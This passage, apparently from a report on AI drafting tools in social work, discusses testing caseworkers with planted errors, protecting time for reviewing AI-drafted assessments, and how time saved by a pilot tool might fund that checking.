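The greatest danger of planting errors to test workers is that a false statement stays in a child's record. Agencies could avoid this by using copies of old cases, though workers would then know they are being tested. If agencies plant errors in live drafts, they would need software that removes them before anyone else can read the file. Workers would also have to trust that managers will use the results to improve the tool and the training. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, workers will have a reason to check defensively and reject anything doubtful.

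### Protected time for review

None of these measures helps a worker who has no time to open the file. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people under time pressure made faster but less accurate decisions with AI suggestions. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had online volunteers predict students' results with help from an AI. Those given more time were better at moving away from a wrong suggestion. The researchers proposed giving people more time on the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, which takes less time overall than extending every case.

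An agency could fairly easily test protected time with its own staff. It could give randomly chosen teams a fixed half-hour to review each assessment, then check whether they catch more planted errors than other teams. Until someone does this, the case for protected time rests mainly on the theory of heavy caseloads and on the better results from offices where workers had time to look things up.

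Some of the time that AI saves could go to careful checking. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement of the November guidance, an AI tool piloted in Swindon cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30 and the write-up from four hours to an hour and a half. That saves three and a half hours per assessment, so half an hour of checking would use a seventh of the saving. The shorter conversations are also worth checking, since an hour less with the client is an odd result for a tool meant to give social workers more time with people.

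Managers may want to use the time AI saves for something other than checking its drafts. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that the British Association of Social Workers has asked employers to use AI to give staff more time for relationships with clients, not to justify larger caseloads or redundancies. A council that wants its staff to check AI drafts would have to set aside time for this before deciding how many extra assessments the tool allows.
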